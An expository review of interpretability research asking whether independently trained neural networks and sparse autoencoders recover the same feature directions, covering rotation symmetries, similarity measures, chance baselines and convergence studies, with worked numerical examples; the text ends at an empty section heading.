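# Do Independently Trained Networks and Sparse Autoencoders Find the Same Feature Directions, and What Would That Show?

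## What would make a set of feature directions arbitrary?

A feature direction is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that researchers take to stand for one property of the input, such as the language of a text or the presence of a cat in a picture. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its inner workings, use such directions to describe, monitor and alter models. But the same internal activity can be written in infinitely many coordinate systems, and switching between them often changes nothing the network computes. A set of directions is arbitrary if another set would have done just as well, and only the analyst's choice or the luck of one training run picked out this one. One way to check is to train again from a different random start and see whether the same directions come back.

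### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each unit takes a numerical value, its activation, on any given input. The activations of a layer together form an activation vector. For example, a layer with 512 units has an activation vector of 512 numbers, which is a point in a 512-dimensional space. A basis is any set of axes in which activation vectors can be written as lists of numbers. The network's native basis has one axis for each unit.

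Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each word or word-piece of a text. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that all this reading and writing goes through linear maps (matrix multiplications).

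A direction need not run along any unit's axis. The standard example comes from word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" as a gender direction, and there is no reason for it to line up with any single coordinate. All the combinations of a few directions make up a subspace. For example, two directions that are not parallel span a plane, and infinitely many pairs of axes describe that same plane.

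Single units are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units, each with its own combination of units. To separate the features, Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of a 512-unit layer.

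An SAE is a second network whose only task is to rebuild activation vectors from a few ingredients at a time. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector x and computes a strength fᵢ(x) for each of the SAE's own units, the latents. It does so by multiplying x by a weight matrix, adding an offset and setting negative results to zero. The second half, the decoder, adds up fixed directions, one per latent, each weighted by its strength:

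x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here b is a constant vector and dᵢ, a vector of length 1, is the decoder direction of latent i. Training jointly minimizes the reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance between x and its rebuilt version, and a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty drives most strengths to zero on any given input, which makes the code sparse. The more recent TopK variety keeps only the k largest strengths. The number of latents m usually exceeds the number of units. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. In the smallest, one latent responded to strings in base64, a way of encoding data as text. In an SAE with 4,096 latents trained on the same layer, three latents did, one mainly for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text.

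### The rotation problem

The simplest network that shows the problem has two layers and no nonlinearity. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, use it to introduce the subject. With weight matrices W₁ and W₂ the network computes

f(x) = W₂W₁x

and its hidden activation vector is W₁x. Take any rotation O, meaning a matrix that preserves all lengths and angles (reflections count too). Replace W₁ by OW₁ and W₂ by W₂O⁻¹. The hidden vector is now OW₁x, with different numbers on the units, but

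(W₂O⁻¹)(OW₁)x = W₂(O⁻¹O)W₁x = W₂W₁x = f(x)

so the two networks agree on every input.

Suppose a network predicts crop yield from rainfall and sunshine. W₁ copies the inputs, so unit 1 represents rainfall and unit 2 represents sunshine. W₂ = (2, 1), so the predicted yield is 2 × rainfall + sunshine. Let O be the rotation of about 53 degrees with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Unit 1 then equals 0.6 × rainfall − 0.8 × sunshine, unit 2 equals 0.8 × rainfall + 0.6 × sunshine, and the output weights W₂O⁻¹ become (0.4, 2.2).

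| Rain, sun | Units before rotation | Units after rotation | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1, 2 | −1, 2 | 4 |
| 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0.4, 2.2 | 5 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 | 2 |

Unit 1 in the first network can be called the rain unit. The second network has no rain unit, but its predictions are exactly as good, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either set of axes. A preference for sparse activity, which SAE training imposes, would favour the first set because, as the last row shows, only the first network has an inactive unit on a day with rain and no sun.

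Any invertible linear transformation, not just a rotation, can change the coordinates between linear layers without changing the model's output. Elhage, Hume and colleagues note that one could apply a random linear transformation M to a word embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow, and get an identical model with completely different coordinates.

Transformers have this freedom too. In an attention head, the part of a transformer that determines which other words to draw on, the scores depend on two weight matrices only through their product. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that rotating both matrices together leaves the loss unchanged. *ARO* (2026) explains that rotating the residual stream leaves the loss unchanged only if the same rotation is applied to the embeddings, every layer and the final output matrix, and the network's normalisation commutes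 with rotations. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream of a trained transformer. The test loss, about 3.02, barely changed. Changing the seed, which fixes the random choices of a training run, made a much larger difference.

Layers that apply a nonlinearity to each unit separately, such as setting negative activations to zero, don't have this freedom in the choice of axes. Even where the freedom is complete, it shows only that other axes would have worked, not whether training picks among them at random.

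### Swapping whole subspaces

Researchers can test a choice of axes by changing activations and observing the output, though this may not settle which axes are right. A common method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about an intermediate quantity the network computes. She runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces the part of the base's activation vector that lies in a chosen subspace with the matching part of the source's. She then lets the network finish and compares the output with the one her hypothesis predicts. DAS looks for the subspace by adjusting a rotation of the activation space, with the network's weights frozen, until as many swaps as possible have the predicted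 effect. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies the method to the residual stream of language models.

Copying the value along one axis from one input's hidden vector to another's can distinguish that axis from others. Geiger and colleagues describe a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, which should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" when the two hidden values sum to more than 1.8. The base input (0, 1) produces hidden values −0.34 and 0.94, and the source input (1, 1) produces 0.60 and 1.28. If hidden unit 1 carried the first input, copying its value from the source to the base would change the answer to "true". But the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Rotating the hidden axes back by 20 degrees and swapping along the first new axis gives exactly the hidden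 vector for (1, 1), whose sum of 1.88 changes the answer to "true".

With a larger subspace the test loses this power over the axes inside it. Let the columns of a matrix B be k perpendicular axes of length 1 that span the subspace. The matrix P = BBᵀ projects any vector onto the subspace, and the swap produces

h_new = h_base − P h_base + P h_source

Replacing B with BQ, where Q is a k-by-k rotation, describes the same subspace by other perpendicular axes. The intervention does not change, because (BQ)(BQ)ᵀ = BQQᵀBᵀ = BBᵀ = P.

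If we replace the first two coordinates of a base vector (1, 2, 5) with those of a source vector (4, 0, 7), we get (4, 0, 5). We can also describe the plane of those two coordinates by the tilted axes (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The source's coordinates along these axes are 2.4 and −3.2, and 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) − 3.2 × (−0.8, 0.6, 0) = (4, 0, 0), so swapping both still gives (4, 0, 5). The two descriptions give different results only when we swap one axis at a time. Swapping along the first original axis gives (4, 2, 5), while swapping along the first tilted axis gives (1.12, 2.16, 5).

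In a version of the language model BERT with 768-dimensional vectors, Geiger and colleagues found a 256-dimensional subspace that carried whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "mammal"), and every swap had the predicted effect. DAS returns 256 axes along with the subspace, but any other 256 perpendicular axes for it would have given the same perfect score. To learn more about what the subspace contained, they had to divide it into smaller ones. A second search within it found that it split almost perfectly into representations of the two words, so the apparent representation of entailment was a pair of word identities.

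Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove a much more general version. They divide the coordinates of a representation into blocks, tie each block to one high-level concept, and ask which changes of coordinates preserve every causal account built on whole blocks. Any invertible change within a block preserves them all, whether or not it is linear. Reordering the coordinates also preserves them, as long as the assignment of blocks to concepts is updated to match. Every other change breaks at least one such account. An experiment that swaps only whole blocks therefore gives evidence for the blocks but not for particular axes within them.

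Within a one-dimensional subspace, only a vector's sign and length remain arbitrary, so repeating the search can show whether it finds the same line. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports two such repeats for a transformer that compares numbers. With two-digit numbers, a second search from a new starting point found a direction about 8 degrees from the first (a cosine of 0.99, where 1 means the same line) that predicted the effects of swaps equally well. With three-digit numbers, the two directions were about 35 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.82), but their accuracies were similar, at 0.86 and 0.80. So even in one dimension, the experiment can leave the direction partly undetermined.

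### The convergence argument

Since neither a network's outputs nor whole-subspace swaps need fix the axes, researchers have looked to repetition for evidence. The argument runs:

1. If nothing in the data, the task, the architecture or the training procedure favoured particular axes, independent training runs would end with axes no more alike than randomly rotated ones.
2. Independent runs end with axes more alike than that, once one disregards order, sign and scale.
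3. Therefore something other than free choice fixes the axes, at least in part.

The allowance for order in the second premise is harmless. Khosla and Williams (2023) note in *Soft Matching Distance* that the numbering of units is often arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their weights leaves the network the same. SAE latents have no inherent order either.

Networks that share a starting point are not fully independent, and they can match because they inherited the same arbitrary choice. Brown and colleagues froze the first two blocks of an image classifier and trained new classifiers on top of them. The units of these networks matched far better than those of networks without the shared blocks. In the crop network, one could rotate W₁ arbitrarily, freeze it, and train W₂ a hundred times, and all hundred networks would have the same hidden axes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse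 Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, discuss a study that matched SAE latents between neighbouring layers of the language model Gemma 2. They learned from the team that built those SAEs that all of them had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on it.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because the "something" in it could be the analyst's tool rather than the network. Bricken and colleagues argue that recurrence across models could be significant evidence that SAE features are "real", or at least reproducible, but concede that the SAE's training process might still produce the features in some consistent way. It is also disputed whether recurrence shows that the network itself uses the directions. Paulo and Belrose argue in the other direction that the hope of listing all of a model's features seems to presuppose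 one objective decomposition, which SAEs trained with different seeds ought to find if it exists.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make a stronger version of the same prediction. They reason that if representations are built from a fixed stock of "atomic" features, SAEs should share directions even when they differ in size or training data. They found that 26 to 59 per cent of features matched between pairs of SAEs trained on different data. For principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions along which the activations vary most, the figure was mostly 0 per cent and never more than 15.

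### Privileged, convergent and interpretable axes

Discussions of this argument tend to conflate three claims. A basis is privileged if it differs measurably from randomly rotated bases, for example in its effect on the computation. (Elhage, Hume and colleagues use the word only for bases that the architecture makes special.) A basis is convergent if independent training runs arrive at it, up to the order, sign and scale of its axes. Axes are interpretable if people can say which property of the input each one represents. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) stress that recurrence differs from content, since one can test whether axes recur without knowing what they mean.

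A basis can be privileged even if independently trained networks don't converge on it. Brown and colleagues trained a convolutional network to 92 per cent accuracy. They then applied a random rotation to its first layer, froze that layer and retrained the rest, and repeated the process layer by layer. The later layers could not undo the rotations, and the damage was about as bad as if the rotated layers had never been trained, so the choice of units mattered. Yet networks trained from different random starts did not end up with the same units, which suggests there are many good bases among a far larger number of bad ones. A failure to converge is therefore weak evidence that the basis is arbitrary.

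Privileged axes can also be uninterpretable. The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean is in a layer whose nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, so its axis has a special role in the computation, but nobody can name a single property that it represents.

The gender direction is the opposite case, because it is interpretable even though the embedding's own axes have no special status. Interpretable directions can also fail to recur. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE latent that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. That description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicted when the latent was active. In a second SAE that differed only in its seed, the best available match had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to stray characters inside longer words.

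Directions may recur even if no one can interpret them. For example, running PCA twice on the same activations gives the same axes, apart from their signs, unless two directions have equal variance. The ​method and the data determine these axes, so the two runs would agree just as perfectly if the network made no use of them.

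## How is agreement between two sets of directions measured, and how much is expected by chance?

To compare two networks, researchers run both on the same inputs. They put each layer's activations in a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit, and subtract each column's mean. Each column is then a unit's response profile, which shows how strongly the unit responded to each input. Let X be the matrix from one network and Y the matrix from the other.

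Many measures reduce two such matrices to a single score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the transformations each measure is invariant to, meaning those that leave its score unchanged. A measure can't distinguish two representations that differ only by such a transformation. A test of whether two networks share axes therefore needs a measure whose score stays the same when the units are reordered but changes when the representation is rotated.

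### Measures that ignore rotation

Several popular measures fail this requirement. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, mostly use in its linear form:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula amounts to comparing two tables of dot products, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which record how similar every pair of inputs is in each network. A rotation Q leaves such a table unchanged, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. In the crop network of the previous section, the activation vectors for the first two days have a dot product of 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 before the rotation and −1 × 0.4 + 2 × 2.2 = 4 after it. CKA scores the two versions as identical, although only one has a rain unit.

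Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on, and averages the correlations. Any invertible linear change of coordinates, not just a rotation, leaves the same weighted sums available, so it doesn't change the CCA score. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this invariance gives every full-rank representation the same score when a layer has at least as many units as there are input examples.

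The Procrustes distance rotates one representation onto the other before comparing them:

d(X, Y) = min over rotations Q of ‖X − YQ‖

If Y is a rotated copy of X, some Q undoes the rotation and the distance is zero.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted their measure for matching layers between two networks to ignore rotations. They argue that a fixed rotation of a layer's output makes no difference to how the following weights learn, provided that the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction. But this doesn't show that the layer's own axes are arbitrary, because its nonlinearity acts along them, as Khosla and Williams point out. Their example is the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. Many of these filters detect edges, but after a random rotation hardly any do. Popular measures such as CKA, CCA and the Procrustes distance still treat the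 original and rotated filters as equivalent.

### A common frame

Two sets of directions can be compared axis by axis only if they lie in the same space. The third coordinate of one network does not correspond to the third coordinate of another, and the networks may have different numbers of coordinates, so a cosine computed directly between their directions would be meaningless.

Units in different networks can be compared by their responses to the same inputs. A unit's response profile is a vector with one entry per input, so profiles from any two networks can be correlated. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did this for every pair of neurons across five language models with different random seeds, using 100 million tokens (words or word-pieces) of text.

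Another option is to fit a Procrustes rotation to the activations and use it to map directions from one network into the other. This works for directions that were not used in the fit, such as the decoder directions of two SAEs. It doesn't work for testing native axes, because the fit removes the difference between the two sets of axes that the test is meant to detect.

The decoder directions of two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same network lie in the same space, so researchers can take cosines between them without running any inputs.

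### Matching axis by axis

The strictest measure pairs every unit of one network with a different unit of the other. For two layers of N units with response profiles xᵢ and yⱼ, the score is

s(X, Y) = max over orderings π of (1/N) Σᵢ corr(xᵢ, y_π(i))

There are N! possible orderings, too many to try one by one, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best in a time that grows only as N³. Applied to the three days of the crop example, the correlations between the original and the rotated units are:

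| | Rotated unit 1 | Rotated unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain unit | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Sun unit | −0.92 | 0.79 |

The best one-to-one pairing matches rain with unit 1 and sun with unit 2, for an average of 0.59, so this measure detects the rotation that CKA did not detect. If we ignore signs, treating an axis and its reverse as the same, the other pairing is best, with an average of 0.76.

Best-match correlation drops the requirement that partners be different:

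s_best(X, Y) = (1/Nₓ) Σᵢ maxⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

In the crop example, rotated unit 2 is now the best match for both original units, and the average is 0.70. The measure is quick to compute and works for layers of different sizes, but it favours large layers because they offer more candidates. The result also depends on which network's units are matched to the other's.

Khosla and Williams use three small networks to show how misleading best-match scores can be. X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, so their score is 0. Z has six units, three identical to X's and three identical to Y's. Every unit of X and Y has a perfect match in Z, so X and Z score 1, as do Y and Z. Someone who saw only those two scores might conclude that X and Y were alike.

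Their remedy, soft matching, treats the comparison as a transport problem. Each of X's Nₓ units is a warehouse holding 1/Nₓ of the goods, and each of Y's N_y units must receive 1/N_y. The score is

s_soft(X, Y) = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the amount sent from unit i to unit j. In the three-network example, each unit of X holds 1/3 but its twin in Z can take only 1/6. The rest has to go to units that X doesn't resemble at all, so the score is 3 × 1/6 × 1 = 0.5. The score is the same in both directions, and for layers of equal size it reduces to one-to-one matching.

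*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) scores both soft matching and Procrustes alignment by the average correlation between paired units after alignment. The gap between the two scores then indicates how much agreement is lost when the alignment can reorder the units but not rotate them.

For SAEs on a shared layer, decoder cosines take the place of correlations. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, pair the latents one to one with the Hungarian algorithm and average the absolute cosines:

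PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/m) max over one-to-one pairings of Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

The abbreviation stands for "pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient". Computing it for two SAEs with 65,536 latents took a few hours. Because the score is an average, very different situations can produce the same value. A score of 0.8 could mean that four fifths of the latents have exact copies and the rest have no counterpart, or that every latent has a partner about 37 degrees away.

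Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, instead give each latent its own score. They train many SAEs that differ only in their seed and pick one as the anchor. A latent of the anchor reappears in another SAE if

maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ) ≥ 0.7

and its reappearance rate is the share of the other SAEs in which this happens. They call a latent stable if the rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their main experiment, with 95 comparisons, a stable latent needs a match in at least 91 SAEs. The rule allows several latents to claim the same partner, but this seems to matter little here, since Hungarian matching selected almost the same set of latents (an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical sets).

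Unlike Song and colleagues, they keep the cosine's sign. One reason to keep it is that an SAE latent's strength is never negative, so a latent that adds the vector d can't replace one that adds −d.

### The rotation test

A matching score of 0.3 means little by itself. To find out how much of it depends on the particular axes, Khosla and Williams rotate one network's axes gradually and watch whether the score falls. De Varda and colleagues apply the following version of the test to language models:

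1. Divide the inputs into 60 per cent for matching, 20 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing.
2. On the matching inputs, pair each unit of Y with the unit of X whose response profile has the highest absolute correlation with its own. Average the correlations of these pairs on the test inputs, reversing the sign for pairs that were negatively correlated in the matching step. This is the native score.
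3. Draw a random rotation Q, with all rotations equally likely.
4. Compute Q^α for eleven values of α from 0 to 1. Q⁰ changes nothing and Q¹ is the full rotation.
5. For each α, replace X by XQ^α, and match and score again from scratch.
6. Repeat with ten different rotations and average the results.

In two dimensions, if Q turns the plane by 60 degrees, Q^0.5 turns it by 30. In more dimensions, a rotation breaks down into turns within separate planes, each by its own angle, and Q^α multiplies each angle by α.

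Rotation preserves every pairwise distance between inputs, so a change in the geometry can't explain a falling score. If the native axes were arbitrary, they would be just one more random choice, and the curve would be flat apart from noise. Khosla and Williams, who score the rotated networks with soft matching, take a steady fall as evidence that the networks converge on similar axes. De Varda and colleagues use best-match scores. These are biased towards large layers, but the bias matters less here because the native and rotated versions of X have the same number of axes.

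Scoring matches on different inputs from those used to choose them matters because the highest of several hundred correlations is high partly by chance. A few extreme inputs can also distort the result. De Varda and colleagues leave out the first token of each sentence, and the last if it is punctuation or a special token, because in most models these tokens had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest and inflated the scores.

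A fall in the matching score shows that the native axes are better than random ones, but not how close they are to the best possible axes. De Varda and colleagues therefore add a ceiling by searching for the rotation Q* of X that maximises the matching score, then scoring it on the test inputs. An ordinary optimiser would soon stray from the set of rotations, so they write Q = exp(S), where Sᵀ = −S. Every such S gives a rotation, so the optimiser can adjust S freely. It starts from S = 0, which corresponds to the native axes.

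The ceiling helps explain a low native score. If the ceiling is also low, the two networks may have little in common for any axes to match. If it is much higher than the native score, the networks have a good deal in common, but their native axes don't line up. De Varda and colleagues found the second pattern in language models. They estimated the ceiling using gradient descent, which may not find the best rotation, so the true gap could be larger.

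### How similar are random directions?

We can calculate the cosine expected by chance between a fixed direction and a random one, both of length 1 in d dimensions. If we choose coordinates so that the fixed direction is the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in size, or 0.04 for d = 512.

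An SAE offers many candidates, and a matching rule picks the best of them. When d is large, the cosine follows a bell curve with variance 1/d, and the probability that it exceeds t is roughly exp(−dt²/2). Among F random directions, the expected number above t is about F exp(−dt²/2). Setting this equal to 1 gives the height that the best candidate should just about reach:

t ≈ √(2 ln F / d)

For F = 4,096 and d = 512, this is √(2 × 8.32 / 512) = 0.18. The approximation errs slightly on the high side (a more exact calculation gives about 0.16). If we ignore signs, each candidate has two chances, so F becomes 2F, and the estimate rises only to 0.19. Quadrupling the dictionary to 16,384 latents brings the signed value to 0.19 as well. By this standard a threshold of 0.7 is extremely strict. It admits directions up to about 46 degrees apart, but the expected number of chance matches for a given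 latent is only around 10⁻⁷³. (That figure comes from the exact distribution of the cosine, because the bell curve is no longer accurate so far from its centre.)

The number of dimensions matters much more than the number of candidates. If all the directions lie in the same 100-dimensional subspace, the best match among the 4,096 candidates is about 0.4. The formula is inaccurate unless d is much larger than ln F, and in very small subspaces the best match can come close to 1.

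Correlations between response profiles have a similar problem. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the activity along two directions u and v is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

The correlation between activations along two directions equals the cosine between those directions only when the activations vary equally in all directions, which they usually don't. If a few directions carry most of the variance, nearly every axis picks up some of the same signal, so unrelated axes can correlate well. In de Varda and colleagues' comparisons between language models, fully rotated axes still scored 0.25 on average.

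Using too few inputs also raises the chance level. With M independent inputs, the best of F unrelated profiles should reach a correlation of about √(2 ln F / M). This is 0.19 for 768 candidates and 376 inputs, which is 60 per cent of the 627 sentences that de Varda and colleagues used. With 100 million tokens, it would be practically zero.

Since the exact chance level for correlations depends on the data, Gurnee and colleagues measure it. They multiply the other network's activations by a random matrix that acts approximately as a rotation, find the best match again, and subtract:

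excess(i) = average over the other models of (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ)

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation of neuron i with neuron j of the other model, and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is the correlation of neuron i with the j-th randomly mixed axis. This score can identify the few neurons that recur, whereas the rotation test averages over a whole layer. They call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, though they acknowledge that the cut-off is arbitrary. For example, a neuron with a best match of 0.8 passes if the baseline is 0.2 but fails if the baseline is 0.4. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses the same cut-off.

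Another control for SAEs is to train them on a network with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues did this with GPT-2, and the share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of thresholds. This makes it unlikely that the SAE method alone creates all the agreement seen in the trained model.

### Rotations inside a shared subspace

A high cosine between directions from two SAEs can rule out that the directions are unrelated without showing that the SAEs learned the same axes. Suppose both have learned two perpendicular directions in the same plane, but one pair is rotated by an angle φ relative to the other. Each axis of the first pair has absolute cosines |cos φ| and |sin φ| with the two axes of the second. The squares of these cosines add up to 1, so the larger cosine is always at least √(1/2), or about 0.707, which it reaches at a rotation of 45 degrees. With a threshold of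 0.7 on absolute cosine, every axis therefore counts as matched at any rotation.

Averaging doesn't solve the problem. If the rotation angle φ is random, the mean absolute cosine of the best pairing is 0.90, which looks like strong agreement even though the axes were chosen arbitrarily. Raising the threshold to 0.9 helps, but about 57 per cent of random rotations would still pass.

The same reasoning works in k dimensions. Write an axis of one basis in the coordinates of the other. The squares of its k coordinates add up to 1, so at least one coordinate must be 1/√k or more in absolute value. A random rotation usually gives a better match than this minimum:

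| Dimensions of the shared subspace | Guaranteed best absolute cosine | Average after a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.10 | about 0.28 |

From three dimensions up, a threshold of 0.7 can detect some rotations, though in three dimensions it will miss many.

The guarantee doesn't directly apply to Gerasimov and colleagues' rule, which uses signed cosines. If the second pair of axes is turned by 135 degrees, one axis of the first pair has a cosine of −0.707 with both. With two perpendicular pairs in a plane, a given axis has a signed match at 0.7 in about half of all rotations. But an SAE may have more than two latents in a plane. Each latent matches about a quarter of the directions in the plane at this threshold, so with ten randomly placed latents, a given direction would have a match about 95 per cent of the time.

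All of this assumes that the directions lie exactly in the shared plane. If each one instead tilts 30 degrees out of it, in directions unrelated between the two SAEs, every cosine shrinks by a factor of cos² 30° = 0.75. Even perfectly aligned axes then reach only 0.75, and a turn of more than about 21 degrees within the plane takes a pair below 0.7, so the threshold does detect many rotations.

The right chance level therefore depends on which alternative one wants to rule out. In 512 dimensions, a cosine of 0.75 is overwhelming evidence that two latents are related. But if both latents lie in a plane that the two SAEs share, the same cosine is no evidence that the SAEs agree on the axes within that plane. To test for agreement on the axes, one can randomly rotate one SAE's directions within the shared subspace, leave everything else unchanged, and run the matching again. Only an original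 score clearly above the scores after rotation would show that the SAEs agree on the axes as well as the subspace.

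## Do the units of independently trained networks line up?

Researchers first tested this on image classifiers. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks closely modelled on AlexNet, each from a different random start. All four reached just under 59 per cent accuracy on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Li and colleagues then correlated every unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another. In the layers they compared, a unit is a filter that the network applies at every position in the picture. They recorded each unit's highest correlation with any unit in the other network.

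Some units had almost perfect counterparts and others had none. In the first layer, the best matches had correlations close to 1 and the worst about 0.3. The share of units without any match above 0.5 rose steeply towards the middle of the network:

| Convolutional layer | Units in the layer | Units with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
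| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Larger layers should have more good matches by chance, but they had fewer, so layer size doesn't explain the pattern. Correlation might miss nonlinear relationships, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much one unit's value reveals about another's. They found much the same pairs.

Li and colleagues also tried matching the units one to one, so that no two shared a partner. For most units this made no difference, but where it did, the new partner was often much worse. They suggest that two networks may have different numbers of units for the same subject. If one network has six filters for human faces and the other has five, the sixth has to be matched with something almost unrelated. Consistent with this, they could predict a unit in one network from a few units in the other, on average 4.7 in the first layer and 2.5 in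 the second. In the deeper layers, the predictions were poor however many units they used. They concluded that the networks share small subspaces but not the axes within them.

A fixed cut-off of 0.5 doesn't show how many of these matches would remain after a rotation. Gurnee and colleagues' score for GPT-2 models takes this into account, and only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons passed. Many of those had simple roles, such as responding to a particular word-piece or letter. This figure isn't directly comparable with those for the image networks, because Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline and averaged over several other models. But both studies found that a minority of units had close counterparts in other networks and many had none.

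### Image networks under rotation

An average over a whole layer can reveal agreement too weak to pass a cut-off for single units. Khosla and Williams applied the rotation test to such averages to see whether image networks converge on similar axes or only on the same subspace, with their axes rotated at random within it.

They compared three kinds of pairs:

- two copies of ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier, trained from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes
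- a ResNet20 and a VGG16, which has a different architecture
- a network trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes

In every case the score was highest with the native axes and fell gradually as the rotation increased. This was true of late layers as well as early ones. Agreement in early layers was less surprising, because researchers already knew that the first layers of image networks tend to learn edge detectors. The agreement across datasets suggests that the shared axes don't depend on one set of classes, though CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar kinds of pictures. Khosla and Williams describe the networks' bases as similar but clearly not identical.

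Khosla and Williams also compared the units of image networks with brain activity. Four people had each seen the same 1,000 pictures three times during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Linear regression, which predicted each voxel from all of a network's units together, gave scores that differed little between types of network or between visual areas. Soft matching showed clearer differences. Convolutional networks matched the ventral stream, the visual pathway associated with recognising objects, better than transformers did. All the networks matched that pathway better than they matched two others associated with functions such as action and social perception. Unlike soft matching, regression can mix a network's units in any proportions, so it doesn't require single units to respond like single voxels.

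Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the comparison to several brain systems, covering both sight and hearing in the full study (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, present this as a generalisation of the older observation that many cells in the primary visual cortex, like units in the early layers of image classifiers, respond to edges at a particular angle.

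Parts of the human visual system respond selectively to faces, places or food, and image classifiers develop similar units. Since these things don't matter to a classifier, their importance to people is less likely to explain the shared axes. Khosla and colleagues report that the native axes require fewer active neurons and fewer connections in later stages than rotated ones, and that the system generalises better with them under biologically realistic constraints.

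Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether a network performs better if its units match another network's. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that either rewarded or penalised soft matching with a reference network. At every layer they tested, the networks pushed towards the reference classified images more accurately than those pushed away, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. This is consistent with the idea that some axes work better than others. However, a network's soft-matching score can fall either because its axes rotate or because it represents different information, so the less accurate networks may have lost useful information as well as useful axes.

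### Trained and untrained networks

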